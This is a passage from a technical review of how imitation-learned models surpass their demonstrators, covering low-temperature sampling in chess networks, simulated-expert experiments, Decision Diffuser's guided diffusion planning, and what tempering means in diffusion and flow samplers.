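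Zhang and colleagues ran two smaller checks outside chess. In one, five simulated experts sorted points into ten classes, each using a version of the correct rule with its own fixed errors. A linear classifier trained on their labels beat the best expert when the rules differed a lot and the temperature was low. The other check used ready-made language models of up to 7 billion parameters on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, where lower temperatures improved the scores. This doesn't show that the models beat their demonstrators, because nobody knows how well the people behind the training data would have done on the same questions.

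### Evidence from other chess models

The idea for ChessFormer came from Maia, an earlier set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players at one level. Every network plays above the level it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues cite the weakest, which was trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, who developed Maia, had already offered much the same explanation in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. They compare playing against Maia to facing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

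Maia reportedly still makes many human-like blunders. When a person makes a terrible move, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact move more than a quarter of the time. In those cases the blunder is the model's top choice, so greedy sampling would repeat it. This gives a rough idea of how many serious mistakes in human chess are too common for low-temperature sampling to remove.

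Greedy sampling could still change many moves. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated model despite its name, predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy, a record at the time. Players therefore choose a move other than the model's top prediction about 43% of the time, though many of those moves are presumably as good.

The best test with strong players comes from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024), by a different group from the one behind ChessFormer. Their model, Allie, has 355 million parameters and was trained on 91 million fast games by players of all levels. Each training game began with the two players' ratings, so Allie can imitate a requested level. Several versions of Allie and a Maia baseline then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess.

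One version sampled at $T = 1$ and imitated players at its opponent's level. Against opponents rated about 1100, it performed at 1134, close to what averaging predicts. Another version played greedily and always imitated 2500-rated players. Against opponents rated about 2500, both versions imitated the same level, so they differed mainly in temperature. The $T = 1$ version performed at 2136 and the greedy version at 2260.

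Greedy sampling thus added about 124 points but still left Allie 240 points below the players it imitated. A version that also looked ahead through possible continuations, using Allie's own predictions of who would win, performed at 2528. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues conclude that neither requesting a high rating nor changing the temperature may be enough to match strong players. Strong players calculate ahead. A network that imitates their moves in a single pass apparently doesn't reproduce all of that calculation, and a vote over its outputs can't supply what is missing.

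Sampling at $T = 1$ can make a network look much weaker than it would if it played its top choices, and part of any gain from lowering the temperature comes from removing that handicap. A large gain is therefore not by itself evidence that a model has surpassed anyone. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), sharpening a chess network's move distribution raised its playing strength by 361 points, though the network had learned by imitating a search engine rather than weak human players. The paper treats strength under sampling as a measure of how concentrated the distribution is, not as a second measure of skill.

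### A hundred experts who each know a fifth of the facts

Researchers can't easily change how scattered chess players' mistakes are while keeping their skill the same. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with simulated experts instead. Three of its authors also worked on ChessFormer. They built a *knowledge graph*, a network of entities joined by facts, with about 25,000 people, places and things and 54,500 facts about them, such as a person's place of death. The entities are invented, so a language model can't have learned the facts beforehand.

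Each expert knows a fixed fraction of the facts, called the *coverage*. In each of the remaining facts, one entity is replaced at random by another of the same type, so an expert may have the wrong place of death for a person. The experts write short paragraphs about entities that mix their true and false beliefs. Abreu and colleagues trained GPT-2 on ten million of these paragraphs and tested whether it could complete the true facts.

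With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, greedy sampling answered more than 80% of the questions correctly, while accuracy at $T = 1$ stayed close to the experts' own level. Abreu and colleagues call this gain from greedy sampling *skill denoising*. It works because about 20 experts give the true answer to each question, while the false answers are spread over many entities, each chosen by only a few experts. With more experts, the false answers are spread more evenly, and accuracy rose.

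The result depends on errors being spread over many wrong answers. If a question had only five possible answers, an expert who was right 20% of the time would do no better than guessing, and neither would a majority vote of such experts. Robot actions can be closer to this case than invented names are, because when the choice is between closing the gripper and waiting, all the errors fall on the same alternative.

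*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) helps show what the model learns in such experiments. Krestnikov trained small transformers on mathematics problems, half with correct solutions and half with wrong ones. To produce the wrong solutions, he assigned false rules to problems at random, and he varied the number of rules. He then measured how often the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one sampled wrong solution, and how much probability the correct solution had relative to all the wrong ones combined.

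| False rules | Correct solution likelier than a sampled wrong one | Correct solution's share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 48% |
| 2 | 79% | 48% |
| 10 | 90% | 39% |

A model that simply matched the frequencies in its data would have a share of 50% in every row. So the model did not come to favour correct solutions as the number of false rules grew. The wrong solutions just had to divide their probability among more alternatives. Krestnikov presents this as a warning about experiments that use only the first measure, since a model can do well on it without any preference for the truth. For low-temperature sampling the same fact is encouraging, because the correct answer doesn't need a majority to win. (The table compares it with a sampled wrong answer, though, and greedy sampling has to beat the most likely one.)

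These models had 3.5 million parameters. In a related experiment with random errors, the correct solution's share rose to 59% at 86 million parameters, so a larger network can do somewhat better than match frequencies. When the errors followed a single consistent false rule, the main experiments showed no preference for the correct solution at any model size.

### Experts who write about what they know

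People who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, and a vote then favours those misconceptions. Abreu and colleagues describe another way for a model to outperform its sources, called *skill selection*. If experts supply more of the data in the areas they understand, the correct answer can be the most common one in those areas even though most people would get it wrong.

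This drops an assumption behind Proposition 1, that each demonstrator's share of the data is the same for every input. For two demonstrators, let $r_i(s)$ be the expected reward of demonstrator $i$ on input $s$, and let $g_i(s)$ be that demonstrator's share of the data for the input. An ideal clone earns $g_1(s)r_1(s) + g_2(s)r_2(s)$. Since the shares sum to 1, its advantage over demonstrator 1 is $g_2(s)\,[r_2(s) - r_1(s)]$, and its advantage over demonstrator 2 is $g_1(s)\,[r_1(s) - r_2(s)]$. To beat both, the clone needs both of these to be positive on average over the test inputs. Adding them gives Theorem 2.1:

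$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\big(r_1(s) - r_2(s)\big)\big(g_1(s) - g_2(s)\big)\Big] > 0.$$

In words, the condition is that demonstrators who are better on an input tend to supply more of the data for it. The earlier operators who each made 90% of the recordings for the object they handled well satisfy this condition, and their clone succeeded 90% of the time at $T = 1$. Skill selection therefore doesn't need a low temperature, although greedy sampling would raise the success rate from 90% to 100%.

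The condition is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose one operator always succeeds, the other always fails, and the good one makes 90% of the recordings. The expression then equals 0.8, but the clone succeeds only 90% of the time, which is worse than the good operator.

To test skill selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the graph into 5,000 areas and gave each expert different knowledge in each. An expert who knows a fraction $c$ of an area writes a fact from it with probability $\lambda c + (1 - \lambda)$. Experts never write about areas they know nothing about when $\lambda = 1$, and write about all areas equally when $\lambda = 0$. With enough experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the graph. Accuracy rose steadily as $\lambda$ increased from 0.8 to 1.

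That range is demanding because people who don't know an area must very rarely write about it. Suppose one expert knows an area completely, while twenty others know nothing about it and all hold the same false belief. At $\lambda = 0.9$, each of the twenty writes the false statement 10% of the time, so there are two false statements for every true one and greedy sampling is always wrong. At $\lambda = 0.98$, there are 0.4 false statements for every true one, and greedy sampling is always right.

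The experiment does not include such a shared belief. As Abreu and colleagues describe it, the false facts were random replacements here too, so ordinary voting may have contributed to the high accuracy. The argument that selection helps with shared errors rests on the theory, which is convincing for an ideal clone, but none of these studies tested it directly. For robot data, the argument suggests having each operator record mostly the tasks and objects they handle well.

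### Skills that no demonstrator has

Voting and selection both pick from answers that some demonstrators already gave. Zhang and colleagues say that ChessFormer offers no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts, or that low temperatures produce new abstract reasoning. The model beats 1000-rated players because it makes fewer of their mistakes. Those players may not usually get through a whole game without a bad blunder, but such a game consists of moves they commonly play.

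Combining knowledge from different experts is harder. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that join two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film received, where no single expert knew both. They trained a larger, billion-parameter model on the separate facts and on 80,000 examples of joined facts that a single expert did know. The model learned the separate facts almost perfectly but answered only 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with about 20% for simple shortcuts. Rephrasing the separate facts in more varied ways raised its accuracy to 37%.

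Accuracy passed 60% when the model could write out the connecting name, here the screenwriter's, before answering. Each step was then a fact that some expert had stated, so the task was again one of skill selection.

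## Decision Diffuser: guidance with reduced sampling noise

Unlike the chess models, a diffusion planner has no list of probabilities that a lower temperature could reshape. Ajay and colleagues instead guided Decision Diffuser's sampler towards a high return and reduced its random noise. The system scored well in 2022, but they tested the noise setting much less thoroughly than the rest of the design.

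### From recordings to an action

Decision Diffuser trains two networks on the same recordings. The larger one is a diffusion model over future states. For D4RL's locomotion tasks, it learns from sequences of 100 consecutive states, each sequence labelled with a return between 0 and 1. Training hides the label a quarter of the time to allow classifier-free guidance.

The smaller network is an *inverse-dynamics model*. Given two successive states, it predicts the action that led from one to the other:

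$$a_t = f_\phi(s_t, s_{t+1}).$$

The planner therefore never models actions. Ajay and colleagues chose this design because motor commands tend to change abruptly from one step to the next, which makes them harder to model than states.

To control the robot, the program repeats this loop:

1. Observe the current state and add it to a memory of the last 20 states.
2. Fill an array of 100 states with Gaussian noise of variance $\alpha = 0.5$, where an ordinary sampler would use 1.
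3. Run 100 denoising steps. Each one overwrites the start of the array with the remembered states, so that the plan begins where the robot is. It then computes the guided noise prediction for a return of 1, with a guidance scale $\omega$ between 1.2 and 1.8 depending on the task, and draws a slightly cleaner array.
4. Take the planned state that comes right after the current one, and ask the inverse-dynamics model for the action that leads there.
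5. Execute that action, throw away the rest of the plan and start again.

The reduced noise also enters in step 3. If $i$ counts the denoising steps down to zero, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and variance that an ordinary sampler would use, the draw is

$$x_{i-1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_{i-1},\, \alpha\,\Sigma_{i-1}).$$

Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ halves the variance at every step, which cuts the typical size of the random disturbance to 71% of normal.

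Planning this way is slow, taking 1.26 seconds per action on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Starting from a partly noised copy of the previous plan cut this to 0.21 seconds with little loss in score.

The guidance is fairly mild. In the earlier annotator example, ordinary conditioning gave 66% good behaviour, and guidance scales of 1.2 to 1.8 would raise that to between 72% and 87%. The fixed target is more questionable. The guarantee of Brandfonbrener and colleagues requires the requested return to fall as the agent collects rewards, whereas Decision Diffuser requests a return of 1 every time it replans. This probably does little harm to a running robot, which can keep collecting reward, but in a task that ends at a goal, a return of 1 may be impossible from most states.

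### The scores of 2022

The table compares Decision Diffuser with behaviour cloning and with CQL, an offline method that estimates action values. All the numbers come from Ajay and colleagues' published results.

| Dataset | Robot | Behaviour cloning | CQL | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | HalfCheetah | 55.2 | 91.6 | 90.6 |
| Medium-expert | Hopper | 52.5 | 105.4 | 111.8 |
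| Medium-expert | Walker2d | 107.5 | 108.8 | 108.8 |
| Medium | HalfCheetah | 42.6 | 44.0 | 49.1 |
| Medium | Hopper | 52.9 | 58.5 | 79.3 |
| Medium | Walker2d | 75.3 | 72.5 | 82.5 |
| Medium-replay | HalfCheetah | 36.6 | 45.5 | 39.3 |
| Medium-replay | Hopper | 18.1 | 95.0 | 100.0 |
| Medium-replay | Walker2d | 26.0 | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| Average | | 51.9 | 77.6 | 81.8 |

Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, and Diffuser, an earlier diffusion planner, 75.3. Decision Diffuser had the best average of the methods compared, without estimating $Q$.

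Where contamination is the obvious problem, as in Hopper medium-expert, Decision Diffuser scores more than twice as high as behaviour cloning. On HalfCheetah medium-replay, it beats behaviour cloning by less than 3 points and scores below CQL. More than half of its average lead over CQL comes from Hopper medium. Without that dataset, Decision Diffuser averages 82.1 and CQL averages 80.0.

The running robots are close to deterministic, which suits return-conditioning. Ajay and colleagues therefore also tested a block-pushing task in which the environment sometimes replaced the chosen action with a random one. With no random actions, Decision Diffuser succeeded 84.7% of the time and CQL 73.2%. At a 10% replacement rate, the figures were 53.2% and 51.2%, and at 15% CQL was slightly ahead. Random actions make the task harder for every method, but Decision Diffuser also lost its lead. Ajay and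 colleagues attribute this to the problem with luck that Paster and colleagues had described.

### Which part of the design helped?

On Hopper, Ajay and colleagues compared Decision Diffuser with three other ways of using a diffusion model. Diffuser generates states and actions together and guides sampling with the gradient of a separately trained reward predictor. CondDiffuser also generates both, but uses classifier-free guidance. CondMLPDiffuser makes no plan and generates only the current action, given the state and a target return.

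| Hopper dataset | Diffuser | CondDiffuser | CondMLPDiffuser | Decision Diffuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-expert | 107.6 | 111.3 | 105.6 | 111.8 |
| Medium | 58.5 | 66.3 | 54.1 | 79.3 |
| Medium-replay | 96.8 | 76.5 | 66.5 | 100.0 |

Classifier-free guidance beat the reward predictor on two datasets but lost by 20 points on medium-replay, the most varied of the three. Planning only states and using the inverse-dynamics model to choose actions more than made up the loss. So the good score on medium-replay, where one might most want to know whether guidance removes bad behaviour, depended on generating actions separately from states.

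The block-pushing results support the explanation about abrupt motor commands. When the robot's commands were changes in position, which vary smoothly, CondDiffuser and Decision Diffuser succeeded about equally often (87.3% and 87.8%). When the commands were joint torques, CondDiffuser fell to 71.8% and Decision Diffuser only to 84.7%.

### Joining two halves of a route

Ajay and colleagues conjectured that guidance with reduced noise also performs stitching. Their demonstration uses an open maze with 500 recordings from A to B and 500 from B to C. The reward increases as the agent gets closer to C. At test time the agent starts at A and must reach C, although no recording covers the whole route.

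They report that the planner manages this, and show a picture of near-straight paths, but give no success rate or comparison with another method. A comparison would have been useful because a clone that sees only the current state might also reach C, since every recording that starts at A leads to B, and those that start at B lead on to C.

The example is also hard to reconcile with the idea of extracting high-likelihood trajectories from the dataset. A model that fitted these recordings perfectly would assign zero probability to a complete path from A to C. The planner could sample such a path in one piece only if the network generalised beyond its data.

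Results on two harder tests are mixed. In one of D4RL's Kitchen datasets, where a robot arm does several household jobs in turn, no recording completes the whole task. Decision Diffuser scored 65 on this dataset, and behaviour cloning scored 51.5. *CleanDiffuser* (Dong, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt nine diffusion methods in one code library, and its version of Decision Diffuser scored 75.0 on the same dataset. That version averaged only 3.0 out of 100 on AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must cross a maze and many recorded segments never reach the goal.

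### No noise, half the noise or all of it

The evidence for reducing the noise comes from one dataset, Hopper medium-expert.

| Noise scale $\alpha$ | Score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 104.3 ± 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 111.8 ± 1.6 |
| 1 | 107.1 ± 3.5 |

Ajay and colleagues conclude that half the noise gives consistently high returns, full noise makes returns more variable, and removing the noise lowers them. If the margins are standard errors over five random seeds, as in their main results, the evidence is stronger that removing the noise lowers returns than that full noise does. Full noise scores 4.7 points below half noise, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.9, so chance could easily explain it. Zero noise scores 7.5 points below half noise, with a standard error of about 1.7. With only five seeds, these statistics are imprecise.

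That is not what a simple temperature argument predicts. If less noise meant likelier plans, and likelier plans were better ones, the score would keep rising as $\alpha$ fell to zero. One possible culprit is the starting array, which $\alpha$ also scales. At $\alpha = 0$ the array contains only zeros before the remembered states go in, and the network hardly ever saw such an input at that stage in training. (Whether scaling the noise amounts to lowering the temperature at all is a separate problem.)

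Reducing the noise also accounts for very little of the improvement over behaviour cloning. Decision Diffuser beat the cloned policy by 59.3 points on this dataset, and by 54.6 points at full noise. Conditioning, guidance and planning had mostly dealt with the weaker half of the data without any noise reduction. Good and bad recordings are easy to distinguish by return here, since they come from an expert and a much weaker policy. Medium-replay, which covers a whole range of skill, would have been a harder test.

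All three runs used guidance, so the ablation cannot show how reduced noise would affect an unguided planner or one with ordinary conditioning.

### Nobody measured the likelihood

The claim that the likeliest trajectories are the best ones has two parts: reduced noise must produce likelier trajectories, and likelier trajectories must earn higher returns. The noise ablation does not measure trajectory likelihood. In the appendix on the ablation, Ajay and colleagues write that sampling with reduced variance "produces high-likelihood state sequences", but the accompanying table contains only returns.

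None of the other appendices reports how likely any plan was. One argues for classifier-free guidance over guidance by a learned $Q$-function, citing other researchers' experience with image models and the known errors of $Q$-functions on unfamiliar actions, but it includes no experiment. Another contrasts Decision Diffuser, which models the score, with Decision Transformer, which models the likelihood of the next action. A list of limitations includes Decision Diffuser's lack of an explicit density estimate. The paper showed that a particular sampler earns good returns, but it never tested the link between likelihood and quality.

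It is also unclear which likelihood they mean. In Hopper medium-expert, expert and weaker recordings contribute equal numbers of time steps, so frequency alone barely favors the expert. The preference has to come from the return label, and "high-likelihood" makes sense only as likelihood given that label. Guidance complicates even this reading because it gives the label extra weight. Dong and colleagues warn that classifier-free guidance can make an agent reject more likely trajectories and so perform worse, which is nearly the opposite of what Ajay and colleagues hoped for.

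A direct test would draw many plans from the same state, estimate the likelihood of each, carry them all out, and check whether the likelier ones earned more reward. Zenn and Geiping made this comparison for answers to a single question. *ExecDiffuser* (2026), a study of planners for self-driving cars, uses much of the necessary procedure and would only need to add the likelihoods. It copies the simulator's state and runs each candidate plan separately for eight seconds, to distinguish the quality of the candidates from the choice among them.

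### Rebuilding the planner

Dong and colleagues replicated the main result, averaging 83.2 on the nine running-robot datasets, slightly above the original 81.8. They used a smaller network and 20 denoising steps instead of 100, and found that 5 steps were enough for most tasks.

Individual scores are much less stable. On Hopper medium, which accounts for most of the lead over CQL, Decision Diffuser's score rose from 79.3 to 98.2 in the new code. Diffuser scored 58.5 on the same dataset in the 2022 paper, 89.5 in Dong and colleagues' tests, and 74.3 in *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026). Network size can matter even more. On one Kitchen dataset, versions of Decision Diffuser with 4, 15 and 60 million parameters scored 56.5, 80.5 and 27.7. Given such large variation, a 5-point difference between noise settings on one dataset is weak evidence.

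Published baseline scores vary too. *AdaptDiffuser* (2023) reports an average of 77.5 for Diffuser, while Ajay and colleagues report 75.3. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists behaviour cloning at 31.9 and CQL at 63.9, far below the 2022 figures of 51.9 and 77.6. The lower scores probably come from tests on an older release of the datasets. With the lower CQL score, Decision Diffuser's lead over CQL would be 18 points instead of 4.

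### Later evidence on noise

Dong and colleagues kept the temperature setting at 0.5 for Decision Diffuser rather than repeating the ablation. They also compared samplers that add fresh noise at each step with deterministic ones. The two performed similarly for planners, but the noisy samplers did better for policies that generate single actions. A deterministic sampler differs from setting $\alpha = 0$ because it still starts from full random noise and is meant to sample from the same distribution as the noisy one. Still, the result suggests that a planner does not depend much on the noise added during sampling.

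Lu and colleagues trained and tested more than 6,000 diffusion models to find a good planner. Their final design, Diffusion Veteran, plans with a deterministic sampler at a temperature of 1, the only planning temperature they considered. It averages 83.5 on the running robots, so a planner can reach this level without reduced planning noise. They still used a temperature of 0.5 for the network that turns plans into actions, and did not vary that either.

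*Training-Free Diffusion Planning with Analytical Local Scores* (2026) does vary the noise, though in a different kind of planner. The planner starts from a straight line across a map and refines it into a feasible path, gradually reducing both the random noise and a smoothing scale. On crowded maps with light smoothing, raising the initial temperature from almost zero to 0.8 increased the success rate from 40% to 72%. With heavier smoothing, the same change cut it from 64% to 4%. On simpler maps, the best settings reached 96%, against 72% at the lowest temperature. Noise helps this planner get away from a poor first guess, but too much ruins the path. The best amount depends on the smoothing, so there is little reason to expect $\alpha = 0.5$ to be right in general.

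### Later evidence on guidance

Lu and colleagues also compared four ways of getting good plans from a model trained on mixed-quality data. They sampled without guidance, with the gradient of a reward predictor, and with classifier-free guidance. The fourth method drew a batch of unguided plans, typically 50, and kept the one that a *critic*, a network trained to predict returns, scored highest. For classifier-free guidance, they tuned the guidance scale and the target return for each task, because a fixed target of 1 could produce unrealistic or unstable plans.

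The table gives average scores. Except on the Adroit tasks, each figure comes from whichever spacing between planned states suited the method best.

| Tasks | No guidance | Reward predictor | Classifier-free | Critic chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 64.5 | 62.3 | 88.6 | 83.8 |
| AntMaze | 68.3 | 71.3 | 57.1 | 83.2 |
| Maze2D | 58.8 | 127.3 | 93.5 | 163.6 |
| Adroit robot hand | 60.9 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 69.5 |

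On AntMaze, conditioning on a high return worked worse than not conditioning on return, even after tuning. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because the target return is fixed, while the return still available changes as the task proceeds. That seems plausible, since their maze rewards subtract a point for every time step, so the best possible return depends on the distance to the goal.

Classifier-free guidance did best on Kitchen, where most recorded behaviour is poor. Lu and colleagues propose that choosing among unguided samples works better when the data contain plenty of near-optimal behaviour, and that guidance works better when they do not. The Adroit results fit this loosely. On the four expert datasets, selecting samples with the critic averaged 115.4 and guidance averaged 111.7. On the four weaker datasets, which mix human demonstrations with attempts by a policy trained to imitate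 them, both methods averaged about 24. If the hypothesis is right, guidance is most useful for the kind of data that prompted Ajay and colleagues to propose it.

### Where the method stands

Decision Diffuser is still a standard baseline, used for example in *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (2025), but it is no longer the strongest method on the running robots. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a diffusion policy called DQL averaged 89.0 on those robots, compared with 83.2 for Decision Diffuser, and 81.3 on AntMaze, compared with 3.0. DQL trains its policy partly to maximise an estimated $Q$, a step that Decision Diffuser was designed to avoid.

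With enough tuning, Decision Diffuser can still compete. Lu and colleagues ran it on the Adroit tasks with 35 combinations of target return and guidance scale for each task, but did not vary the noise scale. Its average of 71.2 was the highest of the six methods they compared, just ahead of another diffusion policy at 71.0 and their own planner at 69.5. Part of that score may come from picking the best of 35 settings.

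## What temperature means in diffusion and flow models

When a model outputs a probability for every action, sampling at temperature $T$ means raising each probability to the power $k = 1/T$ and rescaling. For a continuous plan $x$ with density $p(x)$, the same operation gives a density proportional to $p(x)^k$. Decision Diffuser instead halves the variance of its sampler's noise, which Ajay and colleagues call low-temperature sampling. The two operations agree for a single Gaussian but generally differ for data with several modes, where a sampler with less noise can favour the least common behaviour.

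### Why there is no temperature dial

The tempered density is proportional to $p^k$, so its logarithm is $k \log p$ plus a constant, and its score is $k$ times the original score. A diffusion network predicts scores, so multiplying its output by $k$ seems at first to be enough to temper the distribution.

But a sampler needs a score at every noise level between pure noise and a clean plan. Sampling from $p^k$ in the usual way requires the scores that result from tempering first and then adding noise. Multiplying the network's output by $k$ gives different scores, the ones that result from adding noise first and then tempering.

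A single Gaussian shows the difference. Say the clean data have mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$, and the noised version is $z = ux + v\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise. The signal-to-noise ratio $\eta = u^2/v^2$ starts near zero and becomes very large as sampling proceeds. The network learns the score

$$s(z) = -\frac{z - um}{u^2\sigma^2 + v^2}.$$

Tempering by $k$ keeps the mean and divides the variance by $k$. Adding noise then gives

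$$s_k(z) = -\frac{z - um}{u^2\sigma^2/k + v^2},$$

and the ratio of the two is

$$r = \frac{s_k(z)}{s(z)} = \frac{\eta\sigma^2 + 1}{\eta\sigma^2/k + 1}.$$

With $k = 2$ and $\sigma = 1$, $r$ is about 1.005 at $\eta = 0.01$, 1.33 at $\eta = 1$ and 1.98 at $\eta = 100$. Heavy noise hides how widely the clean data spread, so sharpening should hardly affect the early steps and approach full strength only near the end. A constant factor of 2 is too strong until near the end. In a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, it would leave a third of the original variance instead of the intended half.

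With several modes, scaling the learned score isn't enough, even by a factor that varies with the noise level. Tempering also changes how much probability each mode has, which moves the distribution's mean. At high noise levels, the correct score therefore points toward a different place from the learned one.

### Sharpening within modes and between them

Suppose 70% of operators grasp a cup by the handle and 30% by the rim, with the same spread around each grasp. Global tempering at $k = 2$ squares the densities, so the shares become 84% and 16%, and the variance around each grasp halves. Local tempering also halves the variance but leaves the shares at 70% and 30%. (If the spreads differ, global tempering also favours the narrower mode, where the density is higher.)

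Samplers described as low-temperature or sharpened can do either of these things, or neither.

| Procedure | Change to the sampler | Effect on each mode's share |
|---|---|---|
| Noise scaling, $\alpha = 1/k$ | Adds less noise at each step | Modes near the centre tend to gain |
| Classifier-free guidance | Amplifies the effect of the label | Modes most distinctive of the label tend to gain |
| Temporal Score Rescaling | Multiplies the score by $r$ | None, by design |
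| Correction steps or reweighting | Takes extra steps, or runs many samples together | Approximates global tempering |

### Less noise at each step

For a single Gaussian, if the sampler takes many small steps, multiplying the noise variance by $\alpha$ also multiplies the variance of the finished plans by $\alpha$, which is equivalent to sampling at temperature $\alpha$. Decision Diffuser's setting of 0.5 would then be a true temperature of 1/2.

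When the data has several modes, reducing the sampler's noise causes errors in the early steps. Heavy noise blurs the modes into one broad bump around their average. A sampler with less noise keeps its samples closer to that average, so when the bump separates into modes, too few samples are far enough out to reach the outer ones. Xu and colleagues describe this as too little exploration at high noise levels and too much at low ones. They prove that no single starting distribution makes noise scaling produce $p^k$ for data in general. Shih and colleagues had already called noise scaling a pseudo-temperature.

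Xu and colleagues tested this on a one-dimensional distribution with six equally weighted modes, the left three belonging to one class and the right three to another. They sampled from one class using noise scaling at $k = 10$, guidance at a scale of 10, and their own method, Temporal Score Rescaling (TSR), at $k = 10$. Noise scaling shifted samples towards central modes, and guidance favoured outer ones. TSR kept the three modes equally weighted and narrowed each one.

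Amplifying the label through guidance affects the three modes differently, even though all three belong entirely to the requested class. This is because the modes near the boundary blur into the other class at high noise levels, so the outermost mode is the most distinctive.

Noise scaling also concentrated samples in the middle of two-dimensional patterns, a checkerboard and a spiral. With a model of handwritten digits, noise scaling at $k = 5$ produced 40.4% ones and 28.7% nines, while TSR kept the digits in roughly their usual proportions. The digit test is less clear than the others because handwritten ones vary less than most digits, so their density is probably higher, and true global tempering might also produce more of them.

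For a robot, the central mode is the movement that lies between the others, such as a middle route between a left-hand and a right-hand one. That movement isn't necessarily common or good. The three samplers compared in Decision Diffuser's noise ablation may therefore differ in more than temperature.

### Temporal Score Rescaling

TSR multiplies the learned score by a factor $r$ at each noise level, which is exact for a single Gaussian. The user chooses $k$, which sets the final amount of sharpening, and $\sigma$, which sets how early sharpening begins. In theory $\sigma$ is the spread of each mode, but this is unknown for real data, so in practice people tune both $k$ and $\sigma$. The method needs no training or extra network evaluations. It also works for flow-matching models, because a simple formula converts between velocity and score.

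Xu and colleagues prove that the rescaled score is nearly right for a distribution with several modes if the modes are far apart compared with their width. At high noise levels, $r$ is close to 1, so each sample moves toward a mode as in ordinary sampling. At low noise levels, only the nearest mode matters, so the single-Gaussian calculation applies. The error is largest at intermediate noise levels and shrinks as the modes move apart.

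This kind of sharpening is useful when every mode is correct. One test was estimating the orientation of symmetrical objects, where several answers are right. TSR reduced the average error from 0.444 to 0.356 degrees. Noise scaling reduced it slightly further, to 0.350 degrees, but only with $k$ set to 1,600, a value that has little to do with temperature.

Xu and colleagues applied TSR to $\pi_0$, a flow-matching robot policy from Physical Intelligence, on ten tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. With the best setting, average success rose from 81.7% to 82.8%. Success rose on six tasks, stayed the same on two, and fell on two of the policy's weakest tasks, from 80.7% to 77.3% and from 23.3% to 21.3%.

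Xu and colleagues suggest that sharpening may hurt where the policy is already wrong. This is plausible, but the task with the largest gain, from 80.0% to 88.7%, was also one of the policy's weakest. Each figure comes from 150 attempts, so chance could produce a drop of 3 points on one task. The standard error of the change in the average is about 1.2 points, roughly as large as the average gain.

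One would expect a small effect from their settings, $k = 1.25$ and $\sigma = 0.25$. If $\sigma$ matched the real spread of the actions, TSR would make each mode only 11% narrower. When a block of commands is already four-fifths signal and one-fifth noise, $r$ is still only 1.11.

Even at a much stronger setting, local tempering could not do what Ajay and colleagues wanted from low temperature. It removes jitter within a way of acting but doesn't choose between a good way and a bad one.

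### Approximating global tempering

A sampler needs more computation to change the modes' shares the way temperature does in a discrete model. One approach takes extra random steps at each noise level to bring the samples closer to the right distribution for that level. The result is exact only with infinitely many of these steps, and Xu and colleagues say this approach can take five times as much computation.

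In *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025) reweight a batch of samples instead. Their target at each noise level is the noised density $q$ raised to the power $k$. The target's score is exactly $k$ times the learned score. No noise remains at the end, so the final target is $p^k$, the intended distribution.

Following the multiplied score is still not enough to hit these targets. In the single-Gaussian case, it leaves a third of the variance when $k = 2$, instead of half. Skreta and colleagues correct this by giving each sample a weight $w$ that changes as sampling proceeds:

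$$\frac{d \log w}{dt} = \frac{k(k-1)}{2}\, g^2\, \lVert \nabla \log q(z) \rVert^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Here $g$ is the strength of the sampler's noise, and the constant is the same for every sample. In the Gaussian case, the score is largest far from the mean, so outlying samples get higher weights, which restores the missing spread. The program repeatedly copies high-weight samples and drops low-weight ones.

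Skreta and colleagues tested the method on a simulated system of 13 interacting particles, for which a slower, established method can provide reference samples. They trained a model at one temperature and sampled at a lower one, with $k = 2.5$. Reweighting cut the error in the distances between particles from 0.189 to 0.048, compared with 0.103 for a model trained directly at the lower temperature.

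The method is harder to use with large outputs. Skreta and colleagues also applied it to classifier-free guidance in an image model, to bring the samples closer to the distribution that guidance is meant to produce. The weights varied so much that a few samples received most of the weight, and a whole batch ended up as nearly the same image. They could then either keep one image from each batch of 64 or preserve variety by weakening the weights, which makes the correction inexact. With weakened weights, the score on a test of whether images matched their descriptions rose from 0.16 to 0.28, but the test used only eight descriptions.

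A robot needs only one plan at a time, so near-duplicates would matter less, but it would still have to compute the whole batch.

### Starting noise in flow policies

Because flow-based policies usually add no noise during sampling, only their starting noise can be scaled. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *$\widetilde{\varepsilon}$*, work out what an ideal flow does when the correct actions follow a single Gaussian with mean $m$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

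$$\text{action block} = m + \Sigma^{1/2}\epsilon.$$

Dividing the starting noise $\epsilon$ by $\sqrt{k}$ divides the covariance by $k$, which is exact tempering. Starting from zero noise gives the mean.

With several modes, reducing the starting noise has the same fault as noise scaling. Suppose a policy chooses a single number from a distribution with three equally wide modes, and the left, middle and right modes have shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. Paths in a one-dimensional flow cannot cross, so the middle mode receives the middle 30% of starting points. Halving the variance of the starting noise raises that mode's share to 41%, and with zero noise the policy always chooses it. Global tempering at $k = 2$ would lower its share to 27%, because it is the least common mode.

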